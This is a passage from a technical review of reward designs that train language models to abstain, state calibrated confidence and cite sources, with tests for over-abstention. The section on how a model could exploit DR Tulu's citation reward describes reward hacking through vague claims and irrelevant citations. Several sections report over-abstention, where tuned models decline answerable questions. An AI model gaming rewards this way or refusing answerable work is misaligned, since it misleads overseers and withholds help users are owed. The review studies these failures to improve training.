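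Wei and colleagues tried adding such labels. They marked a question as unknown if the model had failed it in all 256 attempts before training, and gave the model a full point for abstaining on it. This lowered the score for right answers minus wrong ones from 37.2 to 32.7. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned, the same problem Zhu and colleagues described as a dynamic conflict in supervised data.

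### Abstentions the model never samples

GRPO can only reward what the model writes. Suppose all eight samples are answers, three right and five wrong, and the developer uses the threshold rule, which gives 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one. The mean reward is 3/8 − τ. Subtracting it leaves 5/8 for each right answer and −3/8 for each wrong one, whatever the value of τ. As Terven and colleagues point out, the penalty for an error cancels. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.95 would therefore not change how this group trains the model.

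A single abstention restores the signal. With three right answers, four wrong ones and one "I don't know", the abstention's reward is 0.06 above the mean at τ = 0.5 and 0.37 above it at τ = 0.85.

Jha and colleagues ran into this problem on MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice options. The untuned Granite model abstained on 0.03% of them. If that rate applied to every sample, about one in 400 groups of eight would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model was right on 66% of the problems, up from 46%, and abstained on none.

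A supervised warm-up can get abstentions into the samples. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". Random replacements teach the model to use the phrase but not when to use it. Reinforcement learning can then separate good abstentions from bad ones. If a model abstains 30% of the time, about 94% of groups of eight samples contain at least one abstention.

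| Granite 2B on MATH | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with the option to abstain | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
| RL only | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random warm-up, then RL | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| Warm-up on the model's own errors, then RL | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

Jha and colleagues report that the random warm-up halved errors and lowered accuracy by about ten points, which is true compared with the untuned model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the warm-up removed 8 errors but lost 31 right answers, so it is worthwhile only if τ is above about 0.79. The two runs also used different rewards for abstaining, so the warm-up may not explain all of the difference.

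Labels based on the model's own errors did worse than random ones. Jha and colleagues think this is because those labels made the model abstain about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began, and it never recovered. Too much abstention causes the opposite sampling problem. If all eight samples are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model gets no signal that could lead it back to answering.

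### Rewarding honest confidence

A model doesn't have to choose between answering and abstaining. It can give its best answer along with a probability that the answer is right, and leave the decision to someone else. Damani and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to do this with a method called RLCR. Its reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

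Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the probability the model states. If the true probability of being right is *p*, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is 60%, its average reward is 0.36 when it states 60%, 0.27 when it states 90% and 0.20 when it claims certainty. The p² term rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness term, a model could get the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

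Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show how this reward is related to the three-valued one. Suppose software shows an answer only if *q* is at least τ. For a given τ, a shown answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a hidden answer earns 2τ − 1. Now average over every τ from 0 to 1, treating them all as equally likely. A right answer earns

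q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

where *q* comes from the thresholds at which the software shows the answer and q − q² from those at which it hides it. A wrong answer earns −q + (q − q²) = −q². These are the same values that the RLCR formula gives. Rewarding an honest probability is therefore equivalent to training for all prices of an error at once. Giving extra weight to very low and very high thresholds produces a different reward, with harsher penalties for confident mistakes.

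### Letting the user set the threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues adopted this reward after a more direct approach failed. They had put the threshold in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's prompt, varied it at random during training and scored the answers accordingly. In early tests on competition mathematics, the model's abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold. It abstained too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. They attribute this to noise from sampling thresholds at random.

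When the model states its confidence, it writes a probability with its answer, and software outside the prompt hides the answer if the probability is below a threshold. A developer could set a stricter threshold for drug doses than for film trivia, and change either one without retraining. This is the most practical way so far to account for how serious an error would be, provided that the high probabilities are accurate.

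The main result compares this 4-billion-parameter model with GPT-5 on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Wu, Liu and colleagues measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model could abstain, averaged over all thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, the small model gained 0.806 and GPT-5 gained 0.207. If these are natural logarithms, the small model's ratio rose about 2.2-fold and GPT-5's about 1.2-fold.

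This doesn't mean that the small model makes fewer errors than GPT-5, because the measure compares each model only with itself. Their SimpleQA result calls for similar caution. The small model, which they had trained only on mathematics, had a calibration error similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, but it got far fewer questions right. A model that is nearly always wrong can be honest and well calibrated by stating a low probability every time, but it wouldn't be very useful.

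The approach extends to long mathematical solutions, where the model writes out every step and the interface highlights low-confidence steps. Training uses only whether the final answer was right, without labels for individual steps. The gain was smaller here (0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini-2.5-Pro).

### Using agreement between answers

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, base the confidence reward on how consistent the model's answers are. The model answers a question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". A smaller model then groups the answers by meaning. An answer in a group of five or more earns a point if it is labeled "sure", and an answer in a smaller group earns a point if it is labeled "unsure".

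If six answers place Marrin's birth in Perth, three in Dundee and one in Glasgow, "Perth, sure" and "Dundee, unsure" both earn the point. The point doesn't depend on where she was born, so a model could earn it every time by confidently repeating one wrong answer. An and Xu therefore add a separate reward for matching the reference answer.

They trained on Pararel, a set of factual questions about relations between things, and tested on other sets too. Their combined score is high only if a model both answers what it knew before training and abstains on what it didn't know. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

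| Training | Combined score, Pararel | Combined score, TriviaQA | Right answers, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68.4% |
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 26.3% |
| SFT, labels from varied meanings | 76.6 | 47.7 | 24.0% |
| RL, same training data | 73.9 | 65.0 | 47.3% |
| RL, semantic confidence reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.7% |

The middle rows compare supervised and reinforcement learning versions trained on the same data. Supervised training did slightly better on the kind of question used in training, but reinforcement learning did much better on TriviaQA, where it kept almost twice as many right answers. The semantic reward raised the TriviaQA result by about six more points. Most of the advantage over supervised methods on unfamiliar questions therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning itself.

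### Reinforcement learning compared with a separate selector

All these methods change the model that writes the answer. Terven and colleagues asked whether it would be better to leave that model unchanged and train a second component, a *selector*, to decide which answers to show.

They used Qwen3-14B and short factual questions, without documents. For reinforcement learning, they stated the threshold in the prompt and scored answers with the threshold rule. Four versions differed in the number of sampled answers compared (four or eight), whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold or stayed fixed.

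The selector was a fine-tuned copy of the same model that estimated the probability that a proposed answer to a question was right. The researchers trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, adjusted its probabilities on 500 more questions, and showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded τ. They compared it with a simple filter that used the untuned model's estimate, adjusted on the same 500 questions.

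The table averages results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in the reinforcement learning. Utility is per hundred questions.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Errors among answers | Utility | NQ-Open coverage | Errors among answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| RL, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.67 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −7.69 |
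| RL, best version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the simple filter and got a smaller share of them wrong. Its utility was 1.83 points higher (99% interval 1.04 to 2.59), and it was higher in all three training runs. These averages combine two separate improvements. At a threshold of 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. Almost all of the increase in coverage comes from the stricter threshold of 0.85, where the filter showed only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong.

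All four versions trained with reinforcement learning scored far above the untuned model with the same prompt, but the study did not establish that any of the design choices helped. For instance, making the penalty follow the stated threshold improved utility by 3.58 points on average, but the 99% interval ran from −2.24 to 8.42 and one of the three runs got worse. No version scored as high on TriviaQA as the simple filter, which did not require training the answering model.

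The reward itself does seem to matter. In earlier experiments with different questions and settings, Terven and colleagues compared a penalty for errors with a right-or-wrong reward. On TriviaQA, the penalty gave Qwen3-14B an advantage of 16.7 points per hundred questions, which agrees with TruthRL.

Each reinforcement learning run was small, with 504 questions, 252 updates, about 12,000 sampled answers and no supervised warm-up. The researchers had planned to use 1,008 questions but halved the number to save time, before they saw any test results. The selector trained on four times as many questions, although a run took only about a third as long (roughly 0.6 hours against 2). Three runs per version are also too few when runs differ this much. The study is good evidence that a selector is the better use of a few hours on one machine, but it doesn't show much about what reinforcement learning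 could do with more data. TruthRL got large gains with different data and a language model as grader.

A lack of sampled abstentions may not be the main reason for the weak results. The untuned model already abstained on about a fifth of TriviaQA questions, so many groups of eight samples should have contained an abstention, unless the abstentions were concentrated on a few questions. Exact-match grading, which pushes a model towards abstaining, may have contributed, but the selector was trained on the same kind of grades.

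On NQ-Open, which is based on Natural Questions, every method did worse than always abstaining. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, giving a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the untuned model's estimate. But the researchers had adjusted its probabilities on TriviaQA, and those probabilities were too high for these harder questions. Even at a threshold of 0.65, nearly half of the answers it showed were wrong. With the hand-corrected grades, it is unclear whether the selector is better or worse than always abstaining.

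The reinforcement learning models also barely responded to the threshold in the prompt. In the best version, raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered TriviaQA coverage by only 2 points, and coverage fell about as much in the version whose penalty never changed. Wu, Liu and colleagues saw a similarly weak response in a smaller model on mathematics. They also found that a *critic*, a separate network that some forms of reinforcement learning train to predict the reward, gave good confidence estimates. Both studies support estimating the chance that an answer is right before applying the threshold.

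That approach does adjust to the penalty for an error, but it answers few questions at strict thresholds. On a fixed set of 200 TriviaQA questions, the selector answered 45.7% at a threshold of 0.60, 18.8% at 0.85 and 1.3% at 0.95.

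## Rewarding sources in research reports and in references from memory

Developers can give a short answer a single reward based on whether the model was right, was wrong or abstained, but a research report may make fifty claims, and no answer key covers them all. The model also runs its own searches, so developers can't prepare the documents in advance, as they can when they train a model to cite supplied passages. References recalled without a search are even harder to reward, because there are no retrieved passages to check them against.

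### A reward for every claim in a report

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write research reports. They fine-tuned it on about 16,000 examples, mostly from GPT-5, and then used reinforcement learning. The model searches the web and scientific papers, and marks each claim in its report with the IDs of the retrieved passages that support it.

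The main reward came from a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good report on that question. A separate citation reward works like this:

1. Software splits the report into claims and notes which IDs each one cites.
2. It finds the share of cited IDs that match a passage the model's searches returned.
3. For each cited claim, a judge model rates how well the passages support it: fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). This is the claim's recall. Its precision is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't.
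4. For each uncited claim, the judge decides whether it needs a citation. Recall is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Precision is always 1.
5. Software combines recall and precision into an F1 score for each claim and averages the scores.

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of IDs that match

Suppose a report on Isla Marrin, the invented botanist, makes four claims:

| Claim | Citations | Recall | Precision | F1 |
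|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marrin was born in Perth in 1871." | Two passages that confirm it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "She resigned in 1911 because of failing eyesight and a pay cut." | One passage that omits the pay cut, and one made-up ID | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "She described 40 species of moss." | None, but the judge thinks it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Her career shows the value of patient fieldwork." | None, and the judge thinks it needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

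The average F1 is 0.67. Three of the four cited IDs match a passage, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.70.

### How a model could exploit the reward

The remark about fieldwork receives full credit without any evidence. The judge checks only whether an uncited claim needs a source, not whether it is true, so a model could raise its reward by being vague. If the model replaces the count of moss species with "She contributed a great deal to the study of mosses", and the judge decides that this needs no source, the reward rises to 0.85. If the model instead keeps the count and adds ten general remarks, the reward rises to 0.84. A report with one sound citation and nothing else that needs a source receives the maximum reward of 1.

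Irrelevant citations can also raise the reward. If the model attaches a real but irrelevant passage to the moss claim, the claim's F1 stays at 0, but four of five IDs now match and the reward rises to 0.72. A made-up ID instead lowers the reward to 0.64. Checking IDs therefore discourages inventing sources, but not citing real ones that don't support the claim.

The reward also doesn't depend on how serious an uncited claim is. If the third claim were an uncited accusation that Marrin had faked her specimens, the report would still score 0.70.

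These exploits follow from the formula, but the rubric should limit some of them, since a vague report would miss many of its criteria. During training, a language model compares several reports on the same question and proposes new criteria, including negative ones for bad habits. Software then keeps up to five criteria, choosing those that best separate the reports. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to maximise citation precision, which a negative criterion can penalise.

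Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, added further checks to the citation reward. In their version, the share of matching IDs is only one part of a format score:

format score = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Here *v* is the share of IDs that match, and *m* is the share of cited claims that aren't trivially short. The term *d* rewards spreading citations through the report, and *n* rewards having at least six valid sources.

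These checks barely change the incentive. The report with one sound citation would now score between 0.89 and 0.93 instead of 1. Citations make up only a fifth of the total reward, so the trick lowers the total by about 0.01 to 0.02 out of 1. In a report of fifty claims, one unsupported claim lowers the reward by about 0.002, whether it concerns a drug dose or a film's release date. The spread term is also unrelated to evidence, and it penalises a report whose sources all belong in one section.

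DeepRubric's main contribution is how it writes the rubric, which counts for half the reward. Most developers start with a question and ask a language model what a good answer should contain. Zhu and colleagues start with a topic, divide it into a tree of smaller questions and find documents for each. They then write the overall question and its criteria from this evidence, so the criteria cover information that the documents contain.

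### What the citation reward contributes

Both models learned to cite much better. The table shows results on SQAv2, a test that asks for reports on scientific literature. Zhu and colleagues supplied the figures for DR Tulu at 1,000 and 1,900 steps, and the final DR Tulu figures come from Shao and colleagues.

| Model and stage | Citation reward at that stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
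|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, supervised only | – | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu, 1,000 RL steps | Off | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 RL steps | Off | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DR Tulu, 4,000 RL steps | On | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepRubric, supervised only | – | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric, 140 RL steps | On | 91.5 | 72.2 |

Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after step 650 because it had stopped improving and running the judge was slowing training. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The drop suggests that the reward helps maintain good citations, though this wasn't a controlled experiment.

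In their one controlled comparison, they continued training two copies of the model from step 650, one with the citation reward and one without it. At step 1,300, the average score across four tests was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On SQAv2, whose score includes citation quality, the results were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. The reward therefore produced no measurable improvement during those 650 steps. But both copies had already trained with it for the first 650 steps, and the comparison doesn't measure how much it helped then. The 25-point rise in precision from supervised training to the final model is the effect of the whole training process, not of the citation reward alone.

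DeepRubric's published ablations change only how the rubrics are made or revised. The full version averaged 67.1 across three tests after 75 steps, compared with 63.3 for rubrics based on an ordinary search and 64.8 for rubrics written without a search. Every version kept the same citation reward, so the ablations don't measure what that reward or its extra checks contributed.

DR Tulu also had higher citation scores than the commercial systems in the comparison. OpenAI's Deep Research, for example, scored 77.4 for precision and 43.1 for recall. Some of the gap may come from how the systems cited their sources. DR Tulu supplied the exact passages, but the commercial systems gave only web links, so the evaluators had to extract text from the linked pages.

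A medical report can get a good citation score and still contain doubtful evidence. Shao and colleagues tested their model on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. Experts use such information to decide whether a therapy might suit a patient. In one of their instructions for checking citations, the researchers tell the judge to accept a source whose text is unavailable if its title looks relevant, but a title rarely shows whether a paper supports a particular finding.

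In one published answer, the model reports finding no direct measurements of how a variant affects the protein, names the most likely effect, and lists experiments that could settle the question. This partial abstention is useful, but the citation reward gives no specific credit for it.

### Evidence that leads to the answer

A report can cite a source for every sentence and still fail to support its conclusion. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), designed for questions that take several searches to answer.

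Suppose the question is "Which book did the teacher of the Perth-born botanist who studied alpine mosses write?" A language model breaks it into four statements:

1. The botanist was born in Perth.
2. The botanist studied alpine mosses.
3. The teacher taught the botanist.
4. The teacher wrote the book.

A statement counts only if the response names everyone and everything in it, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the final answer. If the pages support every statement except the third, nothing links the botanist to the teacher. Only the fourth statement then connects to the book, so the response scores 1/4 instead of 3/4. If the pages supported the third statement too, the response would score 4/4.

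Zhang and colleagues pay this reward only when the final answer is correct:

reward = correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × chain score/best chain score in the group)

If the best response in the group has a complete chain, a right answer with a chain score of 1/4 receives a reward of 0.775. A wrong answer receives nothing, however good its sources. When the researchers also gave the chain reward to wrong answers, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. They explain that some wrong answers then scored above their group's average, so training made those answers more likely.

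Rewarding only correct answers made the evidence worse. The next table shows averages for a 30-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp questions that every version of the model solved. Each question had about ten statements.

| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported | Statements in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
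| RL, with CaRR | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Even with CaRR, the model connected only about half the statements to its answer. When long searches were allowed, its accuracy on all of BrowseComp was 24.8%, compared with 18.9% under the right-or-wrong reward.

In ablations, removing the chain requirement lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 17.5% to 15.1%, because the model learned to satisfy individual statements with people or things unrelated to its answer. Removing the requirement to name everyone and everything lowered accuracy from 17.5% to 16.5%. No ablation removed only the check that cited pages support the statements, and these figures don't measure citation quality.

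CaRR is also looser than DR Tulu's reward in that it checks the statements against all the cited pages together, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence can still count. It doesn't check claims that aren't part of the question. An "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, which leaves the usual incentive to guess.

### Why penalising unsupported claims shortens answers

The simplest way to discourage unsupported claims in a long answer is to give one point if every sentence has support and zero otherwise. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a five-sentence answer earns the point 77% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer 36% of the time. An answer that makes no factual claims always earns the point.

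In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with such a reward, and its answers became much shorter within a few steps. They had to add a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

Their main remedy is to reward coverage. For each question, two language models list the points that a good answer should include, and a third merges the lists. Some points are required and others are optional. Coverage is 0.8 times the share of required points that the answer includes. Once the answer includes every required point, optional points can add at most 0.2. An answer with three of four required points scores 0.6, and one with all four and half the optional points scores 0.9.

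The version they recommend combines three parts:

reward = 0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preference

The support score is 1 only if the answer has no unsupported sentences. The preference score is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

An evasive answer that passes the length check, covers nothing and loses the comparison earns 0.5. Suppose a fuller answer has coverage of 0.6 and wins the comparison. If its chance of having no unsupported sentence is *s*, it earns 0.5s + 0.34 on average, which is more than the evasive answer earns when *s* is above 0.32. Under the support-only reward, a fuller answer can never earn more than the evasive one.

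Wang and colleagues trained two models on 4,000 prompts, half of them with documents. They tested the models on four sets of questions that measure support:

| Reward | Qwen: fully supported answers | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims per answer | DeepSeek: fully supported answers | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
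| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 |
| All three parts | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

The support-only reward more than halved DeepSeek's coverage. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage, but about 90% of Qwen's answers then contained an unsupported sentence. Wang and colleagues also tried a general reward for detail, which gave credit for each extra supported sentence. It left DeepSeek's coverage at 22.3%, since a model can add supported sentences without adding the ones the user needs.

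They favour the three-part reward partly because it also improved both models on creative writing and on a separate set of checklist tasks. On those tasks, DeepSeek's score rose from 6.4% to 9.5%, while the support-only reward cut it to 1.7%. Someone building a research tool might prefer the two-part reward for DeepSeek, since it gave many more fully supported answers with almost the same coverage. For Qwen, the three-part reward was slightly better on both measures.

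Neither version accounts for how much an error matters. An unsupported remark about the weather lowers the reward by 0.5, as much as an unsupported drug dose does. A developer could at least make safety warnings required points, but if there are ten required points, leaving out a warning might lower the reward by as little as 0.03.

The length penalty could also discourage honest abstention, because a plain "I don't know" might be too short to judge and be penalized as much as a deliberately evasive answer.

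### References from memory

When models wrote biographies without documents, the share that was fully supported stayed near zero whichever of these rewards Wang and colleagues used, which they attribute to how little the models had learned about the people. References written from memory pose the same problem. The invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation are a typical case, in which the model had learned what a reference looks like but not the details of this one.

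A reference is hard to recall because several details must all be right. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each of the author, title, year and journal right, it gets the whole reference right only 66% of the time. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays probably applies here too, since many papers rarely appear in training text and their details follow no strict pattern.

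Demanding more citations can lead a model to invent sources. If a user asks for exactly five papers and the model can reliably recall only three, stopping at three breaks the instruction. A training reward can create the same pressure if it penalises missing sources more reliably than invented ones. In DR Tulu's reward, a claim gets an F1 of 0 whether it lacks a necessary citation or has an invented one. Only a separate check of citation IDs against retrieved passages lowers the reward further for the invented citation, and a model without search has no retrieved passages to check against.

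A bibliographic database could replace the list of passages. Software would look up the reference, compare its details and then check whether the work supports the claim. Without the last check, a model could earn the reward by citing the same famous paper for every claim.

The threshold rule can apply to each reference separately. Suppose a model's five candidate references have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 92%, 60% and 30% of being right. The model should give the first four at τ = 0.5, which might suit an informal reading list, but only the first three at τ = 0.9, which might suit a court filing. At τ = 0.9, listing all five would score −0.74 on average, while listing the first three would score 0.16.

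### Training on corrupted references

Preference optimisation can train a model to favour real references over false ones, and the training data is easy to make. A developer takes a real reference, such as a citation to a court case, and changes the name, year or court. The original becomes the preferred answer and the altered copy becomes the rejected one. Software can make thousands of these pairs without needing examples of references that a model has invented.

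The natural test is how often the trained model gives the real citation a higher score than the altered copy. A high result doesn't show that the model will invent fewer citations. Suppose the model gives the real citation a probability of 0.1% and the altered copy 0.01%. It passes the test, but it would write something else 99.89% of the time, possibly another invented citation.

The DPO loss has the same weakness, because it depends only on the difference between g_good and g_bad. If g_good is −2 and g_bad is −5, training has succeeded by that measure, although the real citation is now only about a seventh as probable as before. Some of the lost probability may go to invented citations that weren't in the training pairs.

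Zhu and colleagues tested DeepRubric's criteria on 750 reports, changing three to five facts in a copy of each. The criteria gave the original a higher score than the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for criteria based on an ordinary search. This is good evidence that the criteria can detect planted errors, which is useful in a reward, but the test doesn't measure how many errors the trained model makes in its own reports.

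To find out whether training reduces invented citations, a developer has to ask the model for new citations and look them up. The results should include the number of correct citations and the number of times the model gave none, because a model can avoid inventing citations by never citing anything.

### Declining to give a reference

Pairs of real and altered references have another drawback, because they can train the model on references it never learned. The training data therefore needs a third option:

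| What the model can recall | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reference | The reference | "I can't give a reliable source" |
| The author and subject | Those details, with a warning that the title is uncertain | A complete reference with an invented title |
| Only the claim itself | "I can't give a reliable source" | An invented reference |

Developers could sort references into these rows by asking the model for each one several times, as they do with factual questions. The middle row is useful because a reader may be able to find the paper from just an author and a subject.

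The evidence that this would work comes from other tasks. TruthRL's three-valued reward removed many factual errors with little loss of right answers, but those experiments didn't score references, which may be harder to get right. If familiar names make a model less likely to decline, as Anthropic found with Claude, the model could be most likely to invent papers by well-known authors. HypoTermInstruct's small gain on biographies of real people is another reason for caution.

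A model could learn to stop inventing citations but keep making the same false claims without them. That may be tolerable for a botanist's birth year, where the missing source prompts readers to check it. For an accusation of fraud or a drug dose, the reward should also favour withholding the claim when the model can't support it.

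## Testing for over-abstention and for failure on new questions

An error rate doesn't show how many right answers a model gave up to reach it. ConfQA made almost no errors on SimpleQA but lost three quarters of its right answers. To find such losses before release, developers need to compare the tuned and untuned models question by question.

### Known and unknown questions

Developers first ask the untuned model each test question several times and count a question as known if the model is right often enough, say in six attempts out of ten. They then put the same questions, none of them from the training data, to the tuned model:

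| | Tuned model answers | Tuned model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Known question | *a* | *b* |
| Unknown question | *c* | *d* |

over-abstention rate = b/(a + b)

abstention recall = d/(c + d)

abstention precision = d/(b + d)

The two "answers" cells should be split into right and wrong answers, because a tuned model will answer some known questions wrongly and some unknown ones correctly. Zhou and colleagues attribute such cases to the cut-off for repeated samples and to the model's sensitivity to prompts. Evaluators should therefore run the untuned model on the final test too, so that they don't mistake chance changes for effects of training.

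Suppose an untuned model answers all 200 test questions, 160 of which are known. The table compares it with two fine-tuned versions, one timid and one selective.

| | Untuned | Timid | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: right / wrong / abstained | 120 / 40 / 0 | 60 / 20 / 80 | 120 / 40 / 0 |
| Unknown: right / wrong / abstained | 0 / 40 / 0 | 0 / 40 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 20 |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 40% | 30% | 30% |
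| Wrong, share of questions answered | 40% | 50% | 33% |
| Over-abstention rate | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Both versions cut the error rate from 40% to 30%. The timid model declined none of the unknown questions. It declined half the known ones, which removed 20 errors but also 60 right answers. It would still rank first on the hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, which divides errors by all responses that aren't correct, with 43% against the other model's 75%.

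An and Xu's combined score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions correctly and one for abstaining on unknown ones. It correctly ranks the selective model (0.69) above the timid one (0). The abstention score can mislead on its own. After R-Tuning on Pararel, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.5 out of 100 for abstention on Natural Questions, but its rate of correct answers had fallen from 27.6% to 4.5%.

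### Choosing the test questions

Results on familiar questions may not carry over. In An and Xu's experiments, R-Tuning on Pararel reduced Llama-3-8B's right answers on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, from 65.3% to 14.6%. Their own reinforcement learning method kept 52.4%. A release test therefore needs several sets of questions, such as these, which use the invented botanist Isla Marrin where they can:

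| Test set | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Another source | Film trivia, for a model trained on botany | Answers what it knows and abstains on the rest |
| False premise | "Why did Marrin turn down the Nobel Prize?" | Points out that nobody offered her one |
| Missing information | A drug dose per kilogram for a dog of unstated weight | Asks for the weight |
| Invented entity | A question about a moss that doesn't exist | Doesn't describe it |
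| Insufficient document | Her birthplace, with a passage about her mosses | Reports that the passage doesn't give it |
| Contradictory documents | Her birth year, with passages giving 1871 and 1873 | Reports both years |
| Ordinary task | "Write a limerick about moss" | Writes it |
| Paraphrase | A training question in new words | Makes the same decision as before |

For each question on which the model should abstain, the test set should also include a near-identical one it can answer. Otherwise a model could pass by declining anything unusual. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests AI agents on pairs of similar tasks, where the agent should carry out one and abstain on the other. When the models could do the first task, GPT-5 abstained on the second 66.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.7%. Across all pairs, Gemini handled both tasks correctly more often, 59.5% of the time against 49.6% for GPT-5,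 apparently because it was better at carrying out the tasks.

Current models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced each right option with a wrong one. With the right option present, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions, the Claude models on 36.1% to 48.5%, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol on 0.2%. Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The rise was statistically clear only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. Some abstentions with the right option present were presumably justified, since a model may have lacked the knowledge to answer, but a high abstention rate is evidently poor evidence that a model detects when the answer is missing.

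The format of a question can also affect how often a model abstains. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) removed the "Unknown" option from questions on which models had chosen it. The models then got about 66% right, where chance would give 50%. The paper concludes that the abstentions came from bias and not inability. That seems too strong, because if the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a third of the answers (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). Even so, a test that offers "Unknown" as an option may overstate how often the model will abstain when users ask open questions.

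### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. A response counts as an abstention if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or corrects a false premise. The table shows the six types of question and how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained when it should have.

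| Type | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | 79% |
| False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds | 53% |
| Out of date | The current audience score of a television series | 95% |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no agreed answer | 73% |
| Missing context | A question whose passage lacks the answer | 69% |
| Unclear intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament | 82% |

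The best model on average, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of such questions with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. One of the worst results was on MediQ, a high-stakes set of medical questions, where models almost never abstained after the researchers removed patient details.

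Training for reasoning made abstention much worse in the two cases where Kirichenko and colleagues could compare a model with its predecessor:

| Model | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
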